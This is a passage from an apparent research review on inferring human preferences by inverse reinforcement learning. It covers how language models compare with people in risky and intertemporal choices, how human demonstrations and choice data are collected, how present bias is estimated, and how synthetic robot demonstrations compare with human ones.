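Simple choices are easier to compare between models and people than conversations, which leave a lot of room for interpretation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the chooser saw the odds or a list of past payoffs. They checked whether the changes that made people favour a gamble also made the models favour it.

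Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people was 0.42. Models trained to reason step by step had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For people, that correlation was 0.14, probably in part because the gambles resembled ones on which people are known to not always choose the higher average payoff.

The models were also more decisive than people, in that a larger share of their answers went to the more popular option. This is weaker evidence about choice noise than it seems, because Ge and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model with answers from a pool of different people. If half the people always choose one gamble and half always choose the other, the pool looks completely undecided even though each person is consistent.

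Language models can also understate how much people vary in where they click on a web page. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used twelve design studies in which 3,431 people had shown where they would click first to complete a task. They asked GPT-4.1 to estimate how many clicks each part of the page would get from a similar population. Its top choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but its distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. People clicked on an average of 9.0 different places per task, while the model predicted 5.4. On a scale from 0, where everyone clicks on the same thing, to 1, where clicks are spread evenly, people scored 0.61 and the model 0.43. A newer model, more detailed personas and more random sampling made little difference. Kuric and Demcak work for a company whose platform runs such tests, so they have an interest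 in the result, but these figures are straightforward counts.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), is more encouraging. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in factors such as income, lifespan and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its choices gave several of these factors about as much weight as people's choices did.

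A model can pass the first of these tests without showing any of the variety found in people. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives, a model that always picks that life will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Similar valuations are better evidence that a model resembles people, but they too describe the average person.

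Even when language models match people's average choices, they can do so through a different process. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied tasks in which the chooser learns the payoffs by trying the options. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but largely because the models gave too much weight to the latest outcomes. A reward fitted to the models' choices might predict people's choices well until the order of the outcomes changed.

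### Money now or later

A language model standing in for a time-inconsistent person should discount the future about as steeply as people do and reverse its choices when they would. Most researchers have tested only how steeply the models discount.

Early results differed on whether language models were more or less patient than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that GPT was more patient than people and chose more consistently, including between earlier and later payments. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models were near the patient end of the range. Some of the estimates made no economic sense because they implied that a reward is worth more simply for coming later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's discounting, and that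 hyperbolas fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But its main analysis excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

More recent work also finds the models patient but casts doubt on their consistency. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire to measure the hyperbolic parameter k, which was about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models. At those rates, $100 in thirty days is worth $72 today to a person and at least $87 to a model. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the premium rose and the delay shortened.

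Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline that only the smaller payment could meet. The best models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the payment that would miss the deadline about half the time, depending on which option was presented first. An IRL method that ignored the order of the options would wrongly infer that the model was indifferent between the payments.

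The most direct test of preference reversal is in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026). They asked each model 100 times to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then to make the same choice with both payments a month later. This is a textbook pair of questions, essentially the one Evans and colleagues used. GPT-4 never reversed, Llama 3 70B reversed in 93% of its answers, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed every time.

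These reversals don't fit easily with the measured discount rates. A hyperbolic discounter takes the $100 today only if k is above 0.1 per day, about eight times the human figure and more than twenty times the models' figure in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study. The mismatch may arise because the two studies used different models, but some models may also have learned the expected answer from a famous example. Bini and colleagues had no group of people answer the same questions, so their test can't show whether the models' reversals are as large as people's. The test also put both questions in one prompt, whereas a person who gives in to temptation does so after time has passed.

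The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones are still inconsistent in other ways. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Like people in experiments from the 1970s, the models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. That reversal depends on how the question is asked, so it can't show whether the same models would walk into the donut shop.

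### Expecting people to be rational

Language models may simulate people too consistently because they overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked models to simulate and to predict people's decisions, then compared the answers with a large set of real decisions. The models' answers were closer than people's choices to expected value theory, which prescribes taking the option with the highest average payoff.

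People, too, expect each other to choose more sensibly than they do. When Liu and colleagues asked models and people to interpret someone else's decisions, the models' conclusions correlated highly with people's. A language model may therefore be better at guessing what an observer would think a person wants than at choosing as that person would. Plausibility is also a poor test of a simulator, because a researcher who expects people to be sensible may accept simulated choices that are more sensible than real ones.

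Training on real choices might correct the mistake. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a language model, on data from psychology experiments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes such models as promising for predicting choices across many kinds of experiment. There is good reason to expect their choices to vary more realistically. If 60 out of 100 people chose the left option, a model trained to predict those choices does best by giving that option a probability of 60%, not by always choosing it.

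Predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than generating a whole sequence of choices. A simulated demonstrator has to build on its own choices, so small errors can lead it into situations that no person would have reached. Centaur's training also provides no explicit reward function, so even perfect predictions would not show what people want.

### What this could do to a recovered reward

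*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) came close to testing how replacing people with a language model affects preference inference. The study's program summarised articles and tried to learn a user's preferred style from their edits to each summary. When GPT-4o was the user, two learning methods did better after one edit than a version that learned nothing, but then stopped improving. With 30 people, one method improved between the first summary and the last, and the other did not. People mostly shortened the text, and their edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. The study doesn't settle which method is better, because the one that improved had only eight human users, some of whom seemed tired. Still, a researcher who relied on the simulation would have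 drawn a different conclusion about the methods.

Some researchers have estimated preferences from both models' and people's choices, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with life stories. But none of these studies ran IRL on a language model's demonstrations, so the effect of too little variation on a recovered reward is an inference. Suppose people choose an option 70% of the time and their stand-in chooses it 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, β times the gap in value is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 for the people and ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 for the stand-in. A researcher who knew the gap would estimate β about three and a half times too high, and so greatly underestimate the noise in people's choices. A researcher who fixed β would overestimate the gap by the same factor. If the stand-in gave the same answer every time, as several models did in Bini and colleagues' test, no finite estimate of either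 would fit best.

The 70% could also come from 70 people who always choose the option and 30 who never do. In that case the stand-in would roughly match how noisy each person's choices are, but it would leave out the 30 who want something else.

If a stand-in is too patient, its choices will not show the effect of temptation. In the lunch example, a naive walker outside the second donut shop gives in only if k is above 0.9 per move. A more patient stand-in, with a lower k, would walk past on every trip. A reward fitted to those trips could be correct for the stand-in but fail to predict that Alice will stop for a donut. A stand-in that reversed its preferences as reliably as Claude 3 Opus would lead to the opposite error, a prediction that everyone gives in. Statistical methods can correct some of these errors, but they need data on real people's choices.

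## Collecting demonstrations and choices from people

Researchers who need real people's choices can use logs of everyday behaviour, ask people for demonstrations, give them a goal in a game, or pay them to choose between options in an experiment. In general, the more control a researcher has over the situation, the less the choices reflect what people want in their own lives.

| Source | What the researcher learns | What stays hidden |
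|---|---|---|
| Logs of everyday behaviour | What people do for their own reasons and at their own cost | What they knew and which options they considered |
| Demonstrations on request | How people think an observer should see the task done | What they would do with nobody watching |
| Games with an assigned goal | How far behaviour departs from a known target | Whether participants adopted the target |
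| Paid choice experiments | How choices change when one feature of the options changes | Whether people choose the same way outside the experiment |

The great advantage of logs is that the people in them chose their own goals. Their main weakness is that they omit information people acted on, which is also why choices look random in the economists' models Rawat and Rust describe. A driver who leaves the motorway early may have heard a traffic report, and a researcher who doesn't have the report may conclude that the driver likes side streets. Collecting more trips, even the 110 million behind the Google Maps study, won't correct this error if drivers regularly act on something the log leaves out.

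### When the experimenter sets the goal

People playing a game with an assigned goal come closest to a programmed demonstrator, because the researcher can compare the recovered reward with the points in the game. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles didn't affect the score. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe, which also left the score unchanged, or dangerous, which meant losing 2 points. The experimenters told participants which colours were safe and paid them two cents a point.

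Safe steps lost no points, so the scoring gave people no reason to hurry. People playing for themselves took efficient routes anyway, presumably because they wanted to finish. A reward fitted to their paths could therefore include a small penalty per step that wasn't in the scoring.

Participants may also enjoy tasks that the experimenter expects them to dislike. In *Working Over Time* (2013; journal version 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger gave people two jobs meant to be tedious, copying rows of blurry Greek letters and completing lines in Tetris. Three participants repeatedly chose against the terms on offer, and Augenblick and colleagues suggest that such people may have enjoyed the tasks and wanted more of them.

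Incentives can remove some of these other motives. Augenblick and colleagues paid $100 in the seventh week to everyone who finished, so nobody could earn more or be paid sooner by moving work to another date. They also required ten tasks of each kind every week, so nobody could avoid the nuisance of logging on. But payment affects who takes part, and Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to work for weeks and wait for $100 may be unusually patient.

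### Showing and doing

People act differently when they know someone will learn from them. Ho and colleagues asked some of their 60 participants just to play the tile game. They told the others that another person would watch their moves, work out which colours were safe and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive this learner's points as an extra bonus.

The teachers walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes stepped back and forth between two colours. They went back to already visited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

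In another experiment, with 60 more people, the reward was at one of three places on a grid. Reaching it would show an observer where it was, but the teachers still tended to choose a route that revealed its location sooner. They did so an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for participants who weren't teaching.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher thinks about the observer's conclusions:

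P(path | reward) ∝ P(reward | path)^α

The right-hand side is the belief of an observer who assumes that the person is just doing the task, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. An observer learns little about orange tiles from a straight walk over white ones, so a teacher makes a detour. In related work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that when teacher and observer both understand an action as a demonstration, each pause, repetition and exaggeration can be meaningful. A standard IRL method would treat them as wasted time or noise.

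Even so, a standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the players'. Ho and colleagues did not allow the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward, which probably helped. Otherwise it might have given orange tiles a positive reward because a teacher visited them repeatedly.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether an IRL method should assume that a demonstrator is teaching. They call people who simply pursue the reward "literal" and people who teach "pedagogic". In their example, a robot must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, given that walking on the pavement is. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

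Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion is much too strong if she was only walking home.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by mistaking a literal person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and may do worse. A robot that reads people literally does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses her actions to help that kind of robot. With a literal person, the same robot does at least as well as one that expects a teacher, because it is right about the person. The proof depends on teachers being more helpful than literal people to a robot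 that reads them literally, as they were in the tile game.

When Milli and Dragan reanalysed the tile game, the literal interpretation did better for the players and slightly better even for the teachers, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The teaching model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did, and it also fit about 10% of the players better. In simulations with this mixture, the teaching interpretation's accuracy fell to 90%, but it still beat the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

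Giving the robot a better model of people's behaviour did not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In a lunch version of their example, three of nine people want to eat at the café, but one of them goes to the park instead. The other six want a donut; four go to the donut shop and two go to the park. Model A correctly assumes that a third of donut lovers go to the park, while model B assumes that two thirds do, so A predicts where people go better. But if both models treat the two wants as equally common, A gives even odds that someone in the park wants a donut, whereas B gives two-to-one odds, which match the true proportions there.

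Model B does better only because its error offsets a second error, the assumption that the two wants are equally common. With the correct proportions, model A would also give two-to-one odds and would be the better model for both purposes. The example is still a useful warning because researchers seldom know how common each want is.

### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that a demonstrator already knows what to do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning, such as a viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best.

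How much an observer can recover depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by assuming that the last genre she watched is her favourite, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much she likes each genre. If she ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

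The observer can learn more if the viewer's choices keep their Boltzmann noise while her estimates of the genres approach the truth. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can then estimate the differences in value between genres from each genre's share of her history. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this estimate improves over time. Her early choices can distort it when the history is short, but they matter less as the history grows.

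Suppose the viewer first samples 15 thrillers and 15 comedies, then watches 63 thrillers and 7 comedies. With β = 1, her later choices imply a gap in value of ln(63/7) ≈ 2.2, while all 100 choices together imply a gap of ln(78/22) ≈ 1.3. Her preference appears about 40% weaker when the researcher treats the 30 exploratory choices as evidence of what she prefers.

Practice rounds reduce this problem, but people may keep improving for weeks. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 54 seconds to transcribe a row of Greek in the first week and 46 seconds in the last. Researchers should keep the practice choices and the order of all choices so they can check whether behaviour had settled.

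### What to record and whom to keep

It matters who gave each demonstration because people differ in what they pursue and how reliably they pursue it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) give each person their own noise level and their own departure from a shared reward, and estimate all of these together. Without a name or code for each demonstrator, a researcher can only fit an average. But these labels don't show which departures are mistakes. A driver who avoids motorways may be misjudging the time or may hate motorways, so calling her departure a bias assumes that it is a mistake.

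Researchers also need a record of what participants knew and remembered. Augenblick and colleagues asked people to choose again without showing them their earlier plans. A reminder might have led some people to repeat the plan just to appear consistent.

Researchers also have to decide who ends the recording. In the lunch example, a recording that stops after three moves ends before Alice reaches the second donut shop, so it looks just like the start of a determined walk to the café. If participants can leave when they like, the data should include their choice to leave. Twelve of the 102 people in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment dropped out after one or two weeks. They may have disliked the work more than the others did, although their first choices looked similar.

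Exclusions can have the same effect as dropouts. Augenblick and colleagues lost one more person's data to a computer error and excluded nine people who, in at least one week, gave the same answer whatever the terms. Such answers make a precise estimate impossible, but they are still informative, because someone who postpones as much work as possible on any terms may be extremely present-biased. Adding the nine people back gave very similar results, which is a good reason to trust the main analysis of 80 people.

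Participants in an experiment usually know they are in a study and have agreed to it, while people whose everyday activity is logged may only have clicked a button. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, note that most people don't read the contracts they accept online, and that a system trained to get more clicks can learn to obtain uninformed consent. Someone who shares her location to get directions has not obviously agreed to let a company infer her preferences from her route. But telling her about the inference may change the data, because she then has a reason to choose routes that teach the system what she wants.

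### Asking the same question twice

To detect time inconsistency, a researcher has to ask a person to make the same choice in advance and again when the time comes. Everyday logs rarely include the earlier choice. For example, a gym's records can show that a member did not come on Tuesday, but not that on Sunday she had planned to.

Both the plan and the choice on the day also need to have consequences. If only the choice on the day is carried out, the plan has no effect and may be wishful. Experimenters therefore commonly collect both and carry out one at random.

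Economists usually measure present bias by b, the factor that O'Donoghue and Rabin's simple discount curve applies to everything in the future. If b is 1, there is no present bias. Suppose a worker decides how many tasks to do on a certain day, for pay that arrives on a fixed later date. Each task earns pay worth 40 units of utility to her, and the effort of doing e tasks takes away e²/2 units, so each extra task is more unpleasant than the last. Apart from b, she does not discount the future.

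When she plans a week ahead, the work and the pay are both in the future, so she maximises

b · (40e − e²/2)

The factor b makes no difference to the best choice, which is e = 40. On the day, only the pay is in the future, so she maximises

b · 40e − e²/2

The best choice is now e = 40b. If she does 36 tasks, b is 36/40, or 0.90.

The payment has to come late. If she immediately received something she valued for each task, the reward and the effort would both be immediate on the day, and she would choose 40 tasks both times, however present-biased she was.

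The result also depends on how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant. If the unpleasantness of effort e grows as e^γ instead of e², the factor is (36/40)^(γ − 1). Augenblick and colleagues estimated γ at about 1.59 and remarked that assuming a quadratic would not be too inaccurate, but with their estimate the drop from 40 tasks to 36 implies a factor of 0.94 rather than 0.90. Researchers can estimate γ by varying the pay and seeing how strongly people respond.

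Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, instead made the work grow almost quadratically with the number of jobs. The first job required one typing task, the second two more, and so on, for a total of J(J + 1)/2 tasks for J jobs. They also asked people to predict their later choices. In the example above, a fully naive worker would predict 40 tasks and a fully sophisticated one 36. A prediction of 38 would suggest that she expected a factor of 0.95 and foresaw about half of her bias.

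### Other reasons to do 36 tasks

A person without present bias may also plan 40 tasks and do 36. If the effort is c times as burdensome as she expected, she will choose 40b/c tasks on the day. We can determine only the ratio of b to c from one plan and one later choice.

| What happens by the day | b | c | Tasks chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias alone | 0.90 | 1 | 36 |
| Effort costs 11% more than expected, no present bias | 1 | 1.11 | 36 |
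| Present bias, but practice cuts the cost by 15% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 42 |

The work can become more burdensome than a person expected, because it is duller than she thought or because she learns that morning that she has an exam the next day. Practice makes the work easier, which can hide present bias completely. People became about 15% faster at copying Greek over the course of Augenblick and colleagues' experiment.

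Surprises don't necessarily cancel out across a large group. Suppose the work is equally likely to turn out 20% easier or 20% harder than average. A person without present bias would plan 40 tasks, then choose 50 on an easy day and about 33 on a hard one. The average, 41.7, is above the plan. In simulations by Augenblick and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty also usually made people look less present-biased than they were. But if most people expect to have more free time than they get, the average will fall below the plan and look like present bias.

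Some study designs rule out some of these explanations. Augenblick and colleagues asked people to divide work between two dates. In their model, the division doesn't change if the work turns out to be equally harder on both dates, but it does change if the first date is unexpectedly busy. They also recorded when people chose, which was on average about eight hours before the midnight deadline, so few were short of time. People who logged in later appeared more present-biased, but they may have been busier or more inclined to put things off.

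Cerrone and colleagues cite a more general result by the economists Strack and Taubinsky. If researchers know only which option people ranked higher at each time, different assumptions about what people learned in between can explain the same changes of mind. Researchers can tell more of these explanations apart if they also measure how strong the preferences are, for example in money.

The random draw can affect the result. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, there was a 90% chance that one of the ten choices made on the day would count, so each had only a 9% chance. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days ahead or when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that use a draw may therefore understate how tempted people are in ordinary life. A researcher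 could reduce this problem by holding the draw before the second choice, so that if the earlier plan isn't selected, the person knows her new choice will take effect.

### Effort, money and repeated sessions

Participants in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment divided tasks between the second and third weeks, first in week one and again in week two. They planned an average of 26.59 tasks for the second week but chose 24.12 when it arrived, about 9% fewer. The estimated present-bias factor was 0.89 for tasks and between 0.97 and 0.99 when the same people divided payments between dates.

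People probably show less present bias with money because they don't have to spend it when they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can wait a month for a larger payment and still buy dinner tonight, but can't borrow an hour of copying from someone else.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided money or work between dates. It found a similar difference but also signs of selective reporting, especially in the effort studies. Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, as would happen if researchers were less likely to report results that showed none. Two correction methods still gave present-bias factors of 0.90 and 0.93 for effort, but a third gave 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Only nine of the studies measured effort,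 so these corrections were based on little data.

The experiment by Cerrone and colleagues is newer than the studies in that analysis. It ran online for three days, and 115 of the 138 people who started it finished. They chose 14% more tasks for future days than for the same day and showed significant present bias for effort but not for money.

| Present-bias factor | Money | Effort |
|---|---|---|
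| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Imai and colleagues, averages | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Imai and colleagues, after correction | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.95 to 1.09 | 0.70 to 0.79 |

Participants foresaw much of their bias. They predicted they would choose 3.09 more tasks for future days than for the same day, and the actual difference was 4.17. They were partly naive and partly sophisticated, as O'Donoghue and Rabin had supposed.

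Careful experiments with real payments therefore barely find the reversal that some language models showed every time they chose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. A researcher comparing a model with people on time inconsistency would do better to use choices about effort than choices about money.

People also differ widely from these averages. Augenblick and colleagues classified 56% of participants as present-biased about effort, but 29% chose more work on the day than they had planned. A person's factor for money was almost unrelated to their factor for effort. However, Akin and Yavas (2023) found that estimates from money choices helped predict how people spread work over a long project, so the two may be related in some settings.

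A person's present bias is only moderately stable from one session to the next. Augenblick and colleagues repeated their three-week procedure with the same people. Those who had cut a particular allocation the first time had about a 35% chance of cutting the matching one the second time, compared with 22% for everyone else. The sizes of the cuts were not significantly correlated. The average cut also shrank, from about 2.5 tasks to 0.7, judging by the combined figures for both rounds. People may have learned to make more realistic plans, or may have remembered their earlier answers. Either way, a present-bias factor measured once poorly predicts how strongly the same person will be tempted a few weeks later.

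### Offers of commitment

Before the second round, Augenblick and colleagues let people raise the chance that their plan would count from 10% to 90%. When this was free, 47 of the 80 accepted. That is weak evidence of demand by itself, since 80 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. But those who accepted had cut their work by an average of 3.58 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.89 for those who declined, so the choices were not just random.

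Few people had a strong preference between staying flexible and committing: 91% stayed flexible when that paid an extra 25 cents, and 90% committed when commitment paid the extra 25 cents.

Augenblick and colleagues describe a study in which some workers chose a contract that paid them less if they missed a target they had set. Workers who worked harder on paydays, a sign of present bias, were more likely to want the contract. But they set their targets at only about a sixth of average output, so it seldom restricted them much. Take-up is also an unreliable measure of foresight, and an even less reliable measure of what someone wants. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment.

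A restriction also does not always change behaviour. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped people procrastinate less and perform better. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2025) and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three original measures of performance.

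## Replacing or supplementing human demonstrations with synthetic ones

Human demonstrations take a long time to collect. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes one project in which operators spent nearly a year and a half steering robots around kitchens. In a much simpler project, a robot trained on 200 demonstrations of moving a drink can between two bins succeeded 73% of the time. Researchers have therefore tried replacing human demonstrations with synthetic ones, or mixing the two. Most direct comparisons of the two come from robotics, where the aim is usually imitation.

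### One algorithm, two kinds of demonstrator

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest early comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training over 500,000 simulated agents by adversarial imitation learning. In this relative of IRL, two programs learn together: the agent and a discriminator. The discriminator receives moments from the demonstrations and from the agent's attempts, and estimates the probability D that each moment came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward is calculated from D, so the agent learns to behave in ways that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's.

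Orsini and colleagues used ten tasks in eight environments, with 11 demonstrations per task. They counted each combination of environment and demonstrator type as a separate task. Two environments, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered robot hand, had demonstrations from both humans and a trained program. Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices at random, scored every agent by the environment's own reward, and looked at which choices the best agents had in common.

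| Design choice | Better with machine demonstrations | Better with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | Situations and actions | Situations only |
| Regularisation, which stops the discriminator from memorising details | Less important | More important, along with smaller networks and slower learning |

The two reward formulas barely differ for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's. If D is 0.99, both give about 4.6. If D is 0.01, the first gives −4.6 and the second gives 0.01, and the first keeps falling without limit as D approaches 0. An agent trained with the first formula is therefore heavily penalised for doing anything the demonstrator never did, whereas with the second it gets almost no reward. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the second formula suits human data because the agent could not have matched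 people exactly, however well it learned.

Timing was one obstacle. The people decided when they had finished, and some of their demonstrations were longer than the 200 steps for which the agent always ran. The agent had to make similar movements at a different speed, which may be why it learned better when the discriminator ignored the actions.

People also pause to think. Suppose someone waits nine steps in front of the door and then reaches for the handle. The record contains ten choices in the same state, nine to wait and one to reach. Fitting a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to these choices would give waiting a value ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than reaching, although the person wanted the door open the whole time. Her decision to reach may also have depended on how long she had waited, which a policy that depends only on the present state can't represent. People may also do the same thing in several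 ways, and a discriminator that memorises the quirks of 11 demonstrations will penalise an agent for lacking them.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. The environment gave its highest reward for a fully open door, and people sometimes stopped slightly short. A few of the hammer demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures. They concluded that machine demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, but acknowledged that two environments are too few for a general conclusion. The study gives stronger evidence that an algorithm tuned on synthetic demonstrations may be badly tuned for human ones.

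### Matched training sets for robots

Later studies have found anything from no gap to a very large one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a robot model whose initial training used only 630,000 simulated trajectories. It matched a model of the same design initially trained largely on real robots. The survey adds that such results are strongest for tasks like grasping, where success depends mainly on geometry, and that simulators are less reliable when friction and contact matter.

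In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between training the same robot model on human demonstrations and training it on synthetic ones. They used 29 simulated tasks, such as moving a bowl to a plate, with 50 demonstrations per task. People produced the human demonstrations by operating the robot remotely. A scripted controller that had access to the exact position of every object produced the synthetic ones. When the controller failed, a language model used the error log to revise the script, and only successful attempts went into the training set.

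| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrations | 56.7% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 96.0% |
| Human demonstrations | 97.7% |
| Human demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 97.4% |

On one group of ten tasks, the controller pushed the robot to its maximum commanded speed in 16% of frames, compared with 3% for people, and its synthetic movements were almost twice as jerky as human ones. They were about as varied, so lack of variety probably doesn't explain the lower success rate with synthetic demonstrations. When Kingetsu and colleagues limited the controller to human speeds and generated the data again, the jerkiness fell much closer to the human level, but success on those tasks rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, against 97.8% with human demonstrations. That improvement is small, given that scores varied by about five points between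 training runs on the original data.

Most of the gap therefore remains unexplained. The shape of the paths and the way the controller picked things up may both matter. The controller normally gripped objects from above, and in another group of tasks the gap was concentrated on three box-shaped objects that don't suit this grip.

Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap by letting the robot practise and rewarding it whenever the simulator registered a success. The robot's paths became somewhat straighter, but it still did not move like a person, and the share of frames at maximum speed stayed near 13%. This method requires a program that can recognise success. Such a program is easy to write when the task is to put a bowl on a plate, but a researcher trying to find out what a commuter wants has no equivalent.

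Synthetic demonstrations had a clear advantage when the tasks changed. When Kingetsu and colleagues moved the objects or altered the goals, the average success of robots trained on human demonstrations fell to about 30%, and the robots never succeeded on 27 of the 57 altered tasks. After reinforcement learning alone, they still never succeeded on 17 of those 27. When synthetic demonstrations of the altered tasks came before reinforcement learning, every task became solvable and average success exceeded 97%. But the controller could demonstrate an altered task only because someone had specified the new goal. A researcher would likewise need to know what a commuter wants before making synthetic demonstrations of her behaviour after the council closes her street.

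### Stretching a few human demonstrations

MimicGen, a system by Mandlekar and colleagues, generates demonstrations from human movements instead of a script. For most tasks, one person gave ten demonstrations. The program cut each into segments, such as reaching for a mug or putting it in a drawer, and recorded the movement relative to the object. For a new arrangement of objects, it shifted each segment to the object's new position, joined the segments with straight lines and had the robot carry out the result. It kept only the attempts that succeeded. The program turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks.

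Training on 1,000 generated demonstrations instead of the ten original ones raised robots' success rate on a threading task from 19% to 98%. In most of the fairer comparisons, robots trained on 200 generated demonstrations did about as well as robots trained on 200 human ones. Increasing the generated set from 200 to 1,000 improved results greatly, but increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 helped little. Physical robots did much worse, succeeding 36% of the time at stacking blocks and 14% at making coffee.

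MimicGen may have avoided the gap in Kingetsu and colleagues' study because its movements were adapted from human demonstrations. *Physical AI* notes that adapted demonstrations carry over people's habits as well as their skill. This explanation is only a plausible guess, however, because the two studies used different tasks and robot models, and imposing human speeds on the scripted controller made little difference.

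A thousand synthetic demonstrations adapted from ten human ones still reflect only ten human performances. This limits what they can show about preferences, and a success rate doesn't reveal the problem. If the adaptations add no information about the person, a standard error that treats all thousand as independent will be ten times too small, because √(1,000/10) = 10.

Filtering by success can also change which demonstrations the data represent. In one gear-assembly dataset, over 850 of the 1,000 generated demonstrations came from three of the ten originals, although the program had tried all ten about equally often. This skew does little harm if the goal is known and any successful method will do. But if a researcher expanded a set of lunch walks and counted only arrivals at the café as successes, the filter would delete every trip on which Alice gave in to the donuts, and those trips are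 the evidence that she is time-inconsistent.

All these studies measured whether the robot or simulated agent did the task, not whether anyone had recovered a person's reward. Even in adversarial imitation learning, the reward mainly serves to train the agent. If the agent learns to imitate perfectly, the discriminator can no longer distinguish it from the demonstrator, so its output D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is 0 for every action. Orsini and colleagues noted that some of the design choices they tested came from a method meant to recover rewards that transfer to new settings. But they compared how quickly and how well agents learned, so their results don't show which design recovers such rewards best.

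### Starting from a theory of choice

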